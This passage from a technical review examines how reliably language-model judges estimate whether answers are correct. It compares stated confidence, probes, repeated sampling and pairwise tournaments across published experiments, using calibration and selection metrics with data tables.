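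Extra calls can also be used to consult more judges. Tian and colleagues gave one model the verdicts and explanations of several others and asked it for a final verdict. With Qwen3-235B as the final judge, accuracy rose from 77% to 86% and the ECE fell from 12 to 6 points. A simple majority vote reached 80% accuracy and an ECE of 11 points. The choice of final judge matters, since GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 50% in the same role.

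### Confidence changes less than difficulty

Michael and colleagues published their analysis plan, then tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions but underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect when it occurs in people.

One of the question sets varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from US life tables. For a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the actual probability was 10%. For 20 years, their average confidence was 81%, and the actual probability was 92%.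 Stated confidence followed the actual probability much more closely in models that reason before answering, with an average correlation of 0.94, against 0.48 for the rest.

The hard-easy effect limits recalibration. A curve fitted on hard problems lowers the judge's confidence, which is the wrong correction for easy ones. This may be partly why so many of the calibration curves Afrin and Shihab moved between domains did harm. Tournament ratings have no advantage here because they also need a fitted curve.

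The models judged existing answers in only one of the six sets. It contained 1,790 answers, 52% correct and the rest deliberately false, and the models tended to be overconfident about them. This task is the closest to an overseer's, but the researchers didn't ask for written reasoning on it as they did on the others, so the result may understate how well judges can do.

### What a probe adds

Radharapu and colleagues trained probes for judges that compare two responses. The judge reasons in writing, mentions any doubts and gives a verdict. The probe then estimates the probability that the verdict is right as a weighted sum of the activations from a middle layer of the model at the last token. The researchers chose the weights that gave the lowest Brier score on 4,000 labelled verdicts.

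The table shows the ECE averaged over six judges with 8 to 70 billion parameters. PPE Correctness comes from the same collection as the training labels, but the probes were not trained on JudgeBench or RewardBench.

| Test set | Stated confidence | Majority of ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.134 | 0.165 | 0.042 |
| JudgeBench | 0.162 | 0.190 | 0.085 |
| RewardBench | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.129 |

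The probes did best on the first two sets and worst on RewardBench. RewardBench is easier (these judges were right on 88% of its pairs, compared with 66% of JudgeBench pairs), so their high stated confidence happened to be accurate there, and the probes were too cautious.

The paper reports that probes need about a tenth of the compute of taking ten samples, but stated confidence also takes only one call. The comparison also favours the probes because they had 4,000 labels and stated confidence had none. Recalibrating the stated numbers with the same labels might have closed much of the gap.

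The AUROC results support this, since recalibration can't improve AUROC by moving scores up or down. On JudgeBench, the average AUROC over seven judges was 0.62 for probes, 0.60 for stated confidence and 0.53 for token probabilities. The probes' main advantage was therefore in calibration. None of the three methods separated right verdicts from wrong ones well, so a method that uses many comparisons instead of the confidence in one might do better.

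Prompting and training can also improve the stated numbers. Radharapu and colleagues found that asking judges to express doubt while reasoning made their stated confidence better calibrated. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains models with a version of the Brier score that rewards them for stating the number closest to their true chance of being correct. This needs labels and permission to retrain the model, but each confidence score then takes only one call.

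### When scores bunch together

Bunching means that a judge gives many answers the same few scores, and recalibration leaves those ties in place. If t is the share of correct-incorrect pairs with tied scores, and a is the share of the other pairs in the right order, then

AUROC = t/2 + (1 − t) × a

With 60% ties, AUROC can't exceed 0.70, even if every other pair is in the right order.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* measured how much GPT-5's scores bunch together. The model rated the quality, not the probability of correctness, of four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values and tied 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt, compared with 16% in the reference scores. Choosing the highest-scoring response, with ties broken at random, achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would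 have achieved over random choice. Recalibrating the scores of five judges with increasing functions barely changed this share.

In 3,662 pairs of responses, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score although their reference scores differed. When it compared the two directly, it favoured the better one about 79% of the time. This is the best evidence that comparisons can recover information that scores lose. But comparing every pair among four responses did worse than scoring them once all the tokens were counted.

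Ties become common when most of a judge's scores fall on a few multiples of 5. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the confidence scores from models without built-in reasoning were multiples of 5, compared with 61% for reasoning models. This rounding alone doesn't explain so many ties, because a judge that used all 21 multiples of 5 from 0 to 100 equally often would tie on only about 5% of random pairs.

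How much scores bunch together also depends on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models rated solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 models gave scores concentrated near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much more of the scale. An overseer may therefore be able to reduce bunching by changing the judge.

Confidence scores attached to comparisons can bunch in the same way. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a Llama model judged which of two documents was more relevant to a search query. Its average confidence was 0.981 when it was right and 0.978 when it was wrong. In about 75% of the pairs where the models reversed their preference after the documents swapped places, their confidence was above 0.95 both times. With judges like these, weighting each tournament result by the judge's confidence would add almost nothing.

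Breaking ties is useful only if the judge has some information about which answer is better. Adding random decimals to the scores would remove every tie without improving the order on average. A probe outputs a continuous number, so ties should be rare, but its AUROC on JudgeBench was only slightly higher than that of stated confidence.

### Are newer models better?

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The models answered the questions themselves and stated the probability that they were right. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that.

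Anthropic's models improved steadily, with the Brier score falling from 0.191 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.149 for Opus 4.5 and 0.103 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time and would have scored 0.182 if it had always stated 76%. Its actual score was lower because its confidence contained information about which answers were right. It used the full range of confidence scores, and its accuracy rose with its confidence.

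Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367. It nearly always stated a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was often wrong when its confidence was high. It would have scored 0.247 by always stating its actual accuracy of 55%. It was also the model that never changed a verdict in Han and Kim's repeated comparisons, so sampling it many times is unlikely to produce better confidence.

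The test doesn't show that Opus 4.6 would be an equally good judge. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Recognizing that such a question can't be answered is probably easier than noticing a subtle mistake in someone else's answer.

The same model looks much worse calibrated on harder questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is a public ranking of models on 2,500 expert-written questions that includes a calibration error based on stated confidence. This measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging, so large gaps count for more than in the ECE. According to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Opus 4.6 answered 34% correctly in February 2026, with a calibration error of 46 points.

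Part of this error comes from how the test was made. Its creators selected questions that earlier models had failed, which makes overconfidence more likely. The answer key also contains mistakes, so a model that is confident and right can be marked wrong and look overconfident. The Wikipedia article cites an estimate by the research organization FutureHouse that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong.

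Even so, scores have improved since the test came out, when every model had a calibration error above 80 points and an accuracy below 10%. In late November 2026, the leading model in the ranking had an accuracy of 55% and a calibration error of 39 points, and the second had 47% and 20 points. The strongest models still overstate their confidence on hard questions, though by less than before. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) found that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and three other models were also overconfident when forecasting, on 300 questions from a prediction market.

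There is less evidence on whether newer judges still bunch their scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, choosing responses by GPT-5.2's direct scores on 500 prompts captured 69% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% for GPT-5 on the full set. The samples differ, and the reference scores are only proxies for quality, but the gap is large. A tournament can add much less when direct scores already work this well.

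An overseer using one of the latest models has to test its direct scores on labelled answers. With 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, an AUROC of about 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.05, which is precise enough to distinguish a useful judge from one that is nearly guessing. If the AUROC is high, recalibrating the direct scores may be enough. If many correct and incorrect answers get the same score, pairwise comparisons are worth testing.

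## Experiments that compare confidence between questions

In relative confidence estimation, a model compares its confidence in its answers to two different questions. Shrivastava and colleagues introduced the method and tested whether many such comparisons separate right answers from wrong ones better than confidence scores the model outputs directly. Their experiment is the main evidence for using tournaments to measure confidence.

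### How the test worked

The researchers tested five leading models of the time on 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice sets, covering subjects such as medicine, law, physics and common sense. Each model answered every question, stated its confidence, and then compared its confidence in that answer with its confidence in its answers to 15 other questions drawn at random. Each question was also drawn for comparison with others, so it took part in about 30 comparisons on average.

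The researchers tried Elo, Bradley-Terry and TrueSkill as rating systems. TrueSkill describes each question's rating as a bell curve, with the best estimate at the centre and a width that shows how uncertain it is. Each result moves the centres and usually narrows the curves, so ratings move less as evidence builds up. In the paper's version of Elo, a result between two equally rated questions moves each rating by 200 points, compared with 16 points at the conventional chess setting, so the last few results count heavily. This may be why Elo beat TrueSkill with only one of the five models.

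The experiments compared the tournament with two other methods. Direct prompting used the confidence the model stated with its answer. Repeated sampling had the model answer each question 15 times, with some randomness, and state its confidence each time. A formula then combined the replies into one answer and one confidence score.

### Large gains for one model, small gains for the rest

The table shows averages over the 14 sets. The tournament columns use the best rating system for each model and measure.

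| Model | Selective AUC, direct | Selective AUC, repeated | Selective AUC, tournament | AUROC, direct | AUROC, repeated | AUROC, tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.819 | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.872 | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
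| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

Across the five models, the tournament raised selective AUC (the average accuracy of the answers a user accepts) by 3.5 percentage points over direct prompting. Both methods ranked answers to the same prompt, so the gain comes entirely from better ordering.

The tournament's selective AUC was 1.7 points higher than repeated sampling's on average, largely because of Llama, which gained 4.9 points. The other four models gained 0.9 on average, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lost 0.1. By AUROC, repeated sampling beat the tournament with three of the five models. The two measures can disagree because repeated sampling sometimes changes the answer. Selective AUC rises when answers are more accurate as well as when confidence scores order them better, so it doesn't isolate the quality of the scores.

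Llama also had the least useful direct scores, with an AUROC of 0.575, where chance is 0.5. Its gain over direct prompting was 6.1 points, compared with 1.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose direct judgments the paper describes as already good. Some of Llama's replies may also have been unusable. In abstract algebra, its selective AUC with direct prompting was only 0.38, while Claude's was 0.80. A model can easily spot a blank or garbled answer in a pair, which would make the tournament look better at finding real mistakes than it is. That Llama gave such answers is only a guess, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the Llama result.

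Reporting the best rating system for each model made little difference, since using TrueSkill for every model would still give an average gain of about 1.6 points over repeated sampling. The tournament had some help from labels, because the researchers tuned the rating systems' settings on 100 labelled questions wherever a dataset had enough to spare.

The results also varied by subject. In college chemistry and conceptual physics, the tournament had a higher selective AUC than both alternatives with all five models. On the three commonsense sets, repeated sampling scored higher than the tournament in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, even when the tournament used the best of the three rating systems. The paper doesn't explain the difference. An overseer can't assume that tournaments will help with everyday reasoning because they help with chemistry problems.

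More comparisons helped up to a point. With 5 calls per question, pairwise comparisons beat the same number of repeated samples by 0.9 points for GPT-4o and 2.2 for Llama. The gains were 1.8 and 3.2 with 10 calls, and 1.8 and 4.9 with 15. The two methods used the same number of calls but only roughly the same compute, since the prompt for a pairwise comparison contains two questions and two answers, while the reply is a single sentence.

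### What the model needs to see

Asking GPT-4o to explain each choice slightly lowered its selective AUC, from 87.2% to 86.8%. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the model sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers. The explanations also made every comparison more expensive.

Hiding the answers hurt performance more. When GPT-4o saw only the two questions and judged which was harder, its selective AUC fell to 81.9%, below the 84.0% of direct prompting. A model can therefore learn something about its chances from the question alone, but it also needs to see the answer. This matters for oversight because a judge that tracks only difficulty will be equally confident in a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question.

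*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* proposes "answer-free confidence estimation" to improve calibration. This result is compatible with the previous one, though the recommendation sounds like the opposite. Leaving out the answers may bring a model's average confidence closer to its average accuracy while removing information about which answers are wrong.

The experiment lacks an important baseline, the average of 15 direct ratings of each finished answer. This would be fairer than direct prompting and repeated sampling, where the model states its confidence in the same reply as its answer. It would also be closer to what a judge does. In the tournament, the model reviews finished answers, which could help even without comparing them. Without the missing baseline, we can't tell how much of the gain came from comparing and how much from reviewing.

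The paper calls relative confidences "more calibrated" than absolute ones in its future work section, but it reports results only for discrimination, and its rescaled ratings are not probabilities.

### Ranking yes-or-no cases

Yoon and colleagues ran tournaments for a different reason, to give language models an adjustable cut-off. A hospital screening for a dangerous condition wants to miss as few cases as possible, while a researcher recruiting for a trial wants few false alarms. Each can choose a suitable cut-off with an ordinary classifier, but a language model that replies only "yes" or "no" doesn't have one. Instructions are a poor substitute. When the researchers told Llama 3.2 3B that wrongly calling a sentence acceptable was the worse mistake, the share of its "acceptable" verdicts that were right fell from 87% to 76%.

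They therefore ranked the cases by Elo rating, with one opponent per case in each round. The main results cover two small models and two datasets. CoLA contains linguistically acceptable and unacceptable sentences, and CliniFact contains medical claims that a study's abstract may or may not support. The table shows AUROC and the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of true "yes" cases found). The AUROC for single verdicts is derived from the accuracy, precision and recall in the paper.

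| Model and dataset | AUROC, single verdict | AUROC, tournament | F1, single verdict | F1, tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, CoLA | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini, CoLA | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CliniFact | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, CliniFact | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

(These are the published figures. An earlier draft by Yoon and colleagues quoted some AUROC and accuracy figures as F1 scores.)

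The F1 comparison is unfair to the single verdicts, which used no labels. The researchers chose the best round and the best cut-off using the labels of the same cases they tested on. A more lenient standard, without any ranking, could account for most of Llama's rise from 0.67 to 0.87 on CoLA, because about 69% of the sentences are acceptable and calling every sentence acceptable gives an F1 of 0.82. On CliniFact, saying "yes" every time gives only 0.42, so the gains there are harder to attribute to leniency.

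AUROC is the better evidence because it doesn't depend on the cut-off. Choosing the best round still inflates it, though probably not by much, because the curves levelled off after 10 to 20 rounds. Drawing opponents at random worked about as well as the Swiss system or a method that paired cases with few links between them.

A single yes-or-no verdict is a weak baseline because it can only sort cases into two groups. The published version adds a stronger baseline, which asks the same question up to 40 times and ranks cases by their share of "yes" replies. The tournament usually did better than this baseline too, but repeated asking sometimes did better on CoLA.

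In the appendix, models were tested on a third dataset, where they predicted from a summary of a patient's hospital notes whether the patient would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. One very small model, Phi-tiny-MoE, had an AUROC below 0.5, so it tended to rank survivors as more likely to die than patients who died. The researchers suggest that it may have been predicting survival instead. Checking the ranking against a few labelled cases would reveal such a reversal.

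### Newer models and other uses

A search found no repetitions of the Shrivastava experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is a small test by Wang and colleagues of a similar method on two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. The method did worse than asking directly.

Their models read a short description followed by a statement, and judged how likely the statement was to be true. The researchers used only cases where the description neither implied the statement nor ruled it out. They showed each pair of cases in both orders, counted a draw if the verdict changed, and computed TrueSkill ratings. They compared the resulting ranking with probabilities people had given. The rank correlation was 0.64 for the tournament and 0.69 for direct prompting with one model, and 0.70 and 0.74 with the other.

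Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing unrelated passages produces noisy verdicts, and that the models reasoned about as much when comparing two passages as when scoring one. But the questions in the Shrivastava experiment were often unrelated too, so this can't be the whole explanation. The direct scores may have been better to begin with. Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to give more finely graded confidence, which leaves a tournament fewer ties to break. The test by Wang and colleagues is also limited because it measured agreement with people's opinions about uncertain statements, not whether answers were correct.

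*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) also uses the method, but treats the ratings as if they were probabilities. It examines whether less skilled models overestimate themselves more, as some psychologists believe people do. It tests six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. For relative confidence, it rescales each model's ratings to run from 0 to 1, averages them and subtracts the model's accuracy. The difference is meant to measure the model's overconfidence.

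This calculation can produce the expected pattern regardless of the models' actual confidence. If a model's ratings are spread evenly around the middle, the rescaled average is about 0.5, so a model with 30% accuracy appears overconfident by 20 percentage points and one with 80% accuracy appears underconfident by 30. The paper reports that the stronger models look underconfident when measured by relative confidence, but not when they state their confidence directly. Weaker models look overconfident by direct statement too, so the main finding doesn't rest on the ratings alone. The sample prompt for the comparisons shows only the questions, so the ratings probably reflect perceived difficulty more than confidence in particular answers.

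### The missing contest with equal labels

None of these experiments shows whether a tournament gives better probabilities, because none recalibrates both methods on the same labelled answers. A search found no test that makes this comparison for the correctness of answers and reports Brier scores or calibration errors. The gap also exists outside research on confidence. According to *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), studies of pairwise comparison often lack adequate pointwise baselines, and studies of pointwise scoring often lack pairwise ones.

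Recalibrating only one of the methods being compared could easily decide which looks better. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), a model stated how likely it was to answer factual questions correctly without looking anything up. Its ECE was a very poor 0.618, but isotonic regression on labelled questions reduced it to 0.029. Almost any recalibrated tournament would beat the model's original stated confidence, but few would clearly beat the recalibrated version.

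*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) reports calibration for comparisons. It uses people's votes to fit a conversion from the gap between a judge's scores for two responses to a probability. The resulting probabilities had an ECE of at most 0.06 for seven of eight judges, but they are probabilities that people will prefer a response, not that it is correct.

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) comes closest to an equal comparison between direct ratings and pairwise judgments. It used 667 questions from the US licensing exam for doctors (USMLE) and 528 from the exam for physician assistants (PANCE). Real candidates' results showed how difficult each question was. Six open-weight models rated each question's difficulty once on a scale from 0 to 100. They also compared each question with at least 40 others,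 in both orders, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the verdicts into ratings.

The researchers used about 70% of the questions as labelled examples to choose the best judge for each method and to fit a model that predicts difficulty from the judge's scores and a few simple features, such as the question's length. They tested the predictions on the remaining questions. The labelled questions were in the same tournament as the unlabelled ones, much like anchor items. The table shows the rank correlation with true difficulty and the typical error (root mean squared error), which is on a different scale for each exam.

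| Information used | Correlation, USMLE | Error, USMLE | Correlation, PANCE | Error, PANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple features only | 0.228 | 0.299 | 0.100 | 1.159 |
| Features and direct ratings | 0.357 | 0.288 | 0.424 | 1.058 |
| Features and tournament ratings | 0.425 | 0.283 | 0.450 | 1.018 |

The tournament did better on both exams and both measures, but the uncertainty ranges for the correlations overlap widely. The labelled questions give some further support, since tournament ratings ordered them better than direct ratings did in 11 of the 12 combinations of judge and exam. The exception was Gemma 3 27B on the PANCE questions, where the tournament ratings were almost useless, with a correlation of 0.06 against 0.15 for direct ratings. That judge's correlation was about the same with 5 comparisons per question as with 40.

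Although this comparison held labels equal, the tournament took about 40 calls per question and direct rating took one. Xiong and colleagues found that 10 to 15 comparisons per question gave most judges about 95% of the full correlation, which would narrow the gap in compute. They didn't test averaging many direct ratings. Using a stronger model was another good use of compute. A single direct rating from Claude Opus 5 correlated at 0.443 on the USMLE questions and 0.488 on the PANCE ones, both slightly higher than the tournament's figures, and required no fitting.

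Difficulty for human candidates also differs from correctness, and the study reports no Brier score or ECE. It shows that an equal-label contest is practical and that comparisons can keep some advantage after fitting, but not that the advantage would remain when the judge has to find mistakes.

Putting the labelled examples in the prompt is less promising than fitting a curve to them. In a companion paper, *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 studied the labelled questions and wrote guidelines for rating and comparing difficulty. The guidelines made judges use more of the rating scale but didn't consistently improve how well their ratings ordered the questions by difficulty. When judges compared two questions, the guidelines' effect on accuracy varied between judges and exams, and the judges' verdicts became more dependent on which question came first.

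We can roughly estimate how an equal-label contest on correctness might turn out by converting the average AUROCs from the Shrivastava experiment into the Brier scores that perfect recalibration would give. This assumes that half the answers are correct and that the scores of correct and incorrect answers form two bell curves of equal width.

| Method | Average AUROC | Brier score after perfect recalibration |
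|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Direct prompting | 0.645 | 0.234 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.741 | 0.206 |
| Tournament with TrueSkill | 0.753 | 0.202 |

Repeated sampling achieves most of the tournament's improvement over direct prompting, so detecting the tournament's advantage over repeated sampling would take a much larger test set. If the difference in squared error between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.15 across answers, about 90 labelled test answers would be enough to detect the tournament's advantage over direct prompting, while detecting its advantage over repeated sampling would take roughly 5,000.

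## Experiments that pick the correct solution from several candidates

In best-of-N selection, a model writes several solutions to the same problem and a judge picks one to submit. The judge, often the same model, has no answer key and can't run the hidden tests. Researchers then count how many submitted solutions are correct. Picking at random would match the average accuracy of a single solution, and even a perfect judge fails when every candidate is wrong.

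Picking the correct solution from several candidates resembles the task an overseer faces when a model produces more work than anyone can check. The labels are objective, since a program either passes its tests or doesn't. But selection tests only how the judge ranks the candidates, and mainly which ones it ranks highest. These experiments can show whether comparisons recover information that direct scores miss, but not whether the resulting confidence is trustworthy.

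### A Swiss tournament among a model's own solutions

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models write 8 or 16 solutions to each problem and then judge their own solutions in a two-phase tournament. The tests included 575 programming problems and two mathematics contests. In each comparison, the model reads two solutions and rates each for correctness from 1 to 10. The higher-rated solution wins, and equal ratings count as a tie.

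1. The first round pairs all the solutions at random. Any solution that has met fewer than two opponents then meets the available one with the closest current score.
2. Each later round sorts the solutions by score and pairs near neighbours, until the budget of comparisons runs out.

A solution's score is its share of wins, with ties counting as half a win. Each comparison has a weight that depends on the two ratings:

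weight = max(|r_A − r_B| / 9, 0.1)

If a solution beats one opponent 9 to 3 and loses to another 7 to 8, the two comparisons get weights of 0.67 and 0.11. Its score is 0.86, while its unweighted share of wins is 0.5. Unlike a Bradley-Terry fit, this score doesn't account for how strong the opponents were.

The baseline rates each solution once on the same ten-point scale and submits the one with the highest rating. With 16 solutions per problem, the tournament raised accuracy on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, from 66% to 73% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 39% to 46% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The largest gain was 10 points, for GPT-OSS-20B on the mathematics contest HMMT. That is a difference of three problems if the test used a single contest of 30 problems, as seems likely from the figures.

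Singh and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 real bug reports from Python projects. The model wrote eight patches for each bug. Patches chosen by the tournament fixed 33.3% of the bugs, patches chosen by direct rating fixed 28.3%, and the first patch written for each bug fixed 26.3%.

Ties probably explain much of the difference. On one programming problem, direct rating gave 12 of the 16 solutions a score of 10 out of 10, and the solution submitted was too slow for large inputs. In the published SWE-bench examples, direct rating mostly ranks the patches in the order the model wrote them. This suggests that many patches tied and that ties went to the earliest patch, which would explain why direct rating did little better than submitting the first patch.

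Pairwise comparison can also mislead the judge. For one bug in the web framework Django, a correct fix of a few lines lost in the tournament to a patch that changed two files and broke something else. Singh and colleagues suggest that a complicated patch can look more thorough when the judge sees it next to a simple one.

The gains above were measured with equal numbers of solutions but not equal numbers of calls. The tournament used up to 48 comparisons, and the baseline used 16 ratings. Singh and colleagues also ran a test with 64 calls for each method. The tournament used 16 calls to write solutions and 48 to compare them, while the baseline used 32 to write solutions and 32 to rate each one once. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on the programming tests with the tournament and 33% with direct ratings. A fairer test would have had the baseline rate each of the 16 solutions three times,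 because extra solutions are of little use to a judge that can't tell them apart.

Rating solutions in pairs still gave better results than rating them singly after the judge was trained. Singh and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write solutions and rate them singly, and another to write solutions and rate them in pairs. Both versions earned a reward for a rating only if it was close to the truth. The version trained on pairs was 6.5 to 7.3 points more accurate on three programming tests, but it again used more judge calls.

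### Do direct scores lack a common scale?

Singh and colleagues attribute the weakness of direct ratings to the lack of a common scale. They cite the Bradley-Terry model, in which many sets of ratings fit the same comparisons, and conclude that absolute scores can't be compared with each other.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The argument applies to ratings inferred from comparisons, so it is a problem for tournaments. A direct rating is based on an outside standard, whether the program is correct, and the prompt defines both ends of the scale. The judge may still apply that standard badly.

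Selection also doesn't need scores that are comparable across problems, because the judge only chooses among solutions to the same problem. The examples suggest two simpler explanations, ties for the top score and mistakes by the judge. On one problem, the judge rated the only correct solution 8 and a wrong one 10.

Averaging several ratings of each response can break ties without pairwise comparisons. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested this on 500 prompts with four responses each. Averaging five scores per response reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the broken ties didn't lead to a better choice.

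The same paper has mixed results for comparisons. With two responses per prompt, comparing them directly achieved 61% of the possible improvement over random choice, while scoring them separately achieved 21%. With four responses per prompt, scoring did better. GPT-5 achieved 80% by scoring each response once and 69% by comparing all six pairs, which took twice as many tokens. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26% by scoring and 12% by comparing. The four-response tests used only 40 and 100 prompts, and GPT-5's direct scores did far worse on the full set of 5,000, so the exact figures are unreliable.

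### Giving direct judgments more votes

*OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger baseline in which the judge gives several direct verdicts on each solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and judged programs for 192 competition problems.

The first experiment used 500 pairs of programs, each with one that had passed the hidden tests and one that had failed. When the judge saw both programs together, it picked the correct one in 86% of pairs. When it saw them separately and gave each a pass or fail, the reported accuracy was 59%.

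The 59% counts a pair as a success only if both verdicts were right. The judge passed 96.4% of the correct programs, but it also passed 37.8% of the wrong ones. These figures imply that it gave both programs the same verdict in about 40% of pairs, usually a pass. Someone who had to choose between two such programs could toss a coin and be right half the time. With half credit for ties, the direct verdicts score about 79%, which reduces the advantage of comparing from 27 points to 7. (The judge could also declare a tie when comparing. If some of its failures were ties, half credit would raise the 86% as well.)

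The other tests used 64 hard problems, on which a single program was right 11% of the time. For half of these problems, at least one of the 20 original programs was correct, so the highest possible score without rewriting the programs was 50%.

| Programs | How the judge chose | Total calls, including writing | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 originals | 4 comparisons per program | 60 | 23% |
| 20 originals | 14 pass-or-fail verdicts per program | 300 | 26% |
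| Each refined separately | 8 pass-or-fail verdicts per program | 300 | 41% |
| Refined using the judge's comparisons | 10 comparisons per program in the last round | 285 | 50% |

On the original programs, 280 direct verdicts did better than 40 comparisons by only about two problems. The comparisons used a seventh of the judge calls and, because each prompt held two programs, about 30% of the input. This is good evidence that comparing can be efficient, but it doesn't show which method would do better with equal budgets, because nobody tried 140 comparisons on the same programs.

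The refined version of the tournament has three rounds. Each round compares every program with four others and ranks the programs with a Bradley-Terry model. The bottom quarter is then dropped, and the language model rewrites the rest using the judge's criticisms, while the originals of the top quarter are also kept. For the baseline, the language model revised each program six times without seeing the others. The programs were about equally good on average (36% correct for the tournament and 33% for the baseline), but the tournament's final choice was correct more often.

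Zhou and colleagues attribute the 9-point difference entirely to better selection. That is plausible but not certain, because the difference amounts to about six problems, and two pools with the same average accuracy can differ in how many problems have at least one correct program. The paper also reports that the tournament solved 27 problems the baseline missed, and the baseline solved one the tournament missed. But this count credits the baseline with a problem only when all the programs tied for first place were correct. If ties were broken at random, the baseline would solve about 26 problems on average, compared with the tournament's 32.

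The method did less well on 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The tournament's choice was right 58.5% of the time before any rewriting and 54.3% after two rounds. Accuracy rose in mathematics, biology and physics, but it fell from 75% to 50% in the humanities and social sciences and from 70% to 40% in a mixed category. Those two categories had only 8 and 10 questions, so the declines come from about five questions in total. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the judge is unreliable in these subjects and that each round of rewriting amplifies its mistakes. The test didn't include a direct-scoring baseline, so we can't tell whether direct scores would have done better.

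### Criteria matter as well as pairing

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) splits each comparison into five narrower ones. For a mathematics problem, the judge compares two solutions in separate prompts on aspects such as unit conversions, edge cases and knowledge of the subject. Each prompt runs twice, once with the solutions in each order. If the two verdicts disagree, that aspect's vote goes to one of the solutions at random. The solution with more votes advances in a knockout among eight candidates.

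In the tests, three models wrote solutions to five kinds of task, including mathematics contests, multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and chess. The tournament had the best result in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The exception was one of the chess tasks, where taking Gemini 3.1 Pro's most common answer got one more question right out of 300.

In ten of the combinations, a smaller model judged a stronger one's work. GPT-5-mini judged GPT-5.2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro. This matters for oversight because people may have to rely on weaker models to judge stronger ones. In the other five, GPT-5-mini judged Qwen3-8B, a weaker model.

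The table covers the ten combinations with weaker judges. The third column gives results for a tournament where the judge answers the general question "which solution is better?" five times per match. Figures are percentages correct, except for choosing a chess move, where they are a chess program's evaluation of the resulting position, measured in pawns.

| Writer and task | Most common answer | Pass or fail on five aspects | Pairs, general question | Pairs, five aspects |
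|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIME | 96.7 | 96.7 | 95.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | 50.5 | 50.5 | 49.5 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 48.0 | 46.3 | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, legal chess moves | 99.0 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, best chess move | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2, AIME | 66.0 | 78.0 | 69.3 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.2, HMMT | 26.9 | 36.6 | 31.2 | 39.8 |
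| GPT-5.2, Humanity's Last Exam | 12.0 | 12.7 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.2, legal chess moves | 52.7 | 62.0 | 61.7 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.2, best chess move | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.52 | 1.98 |

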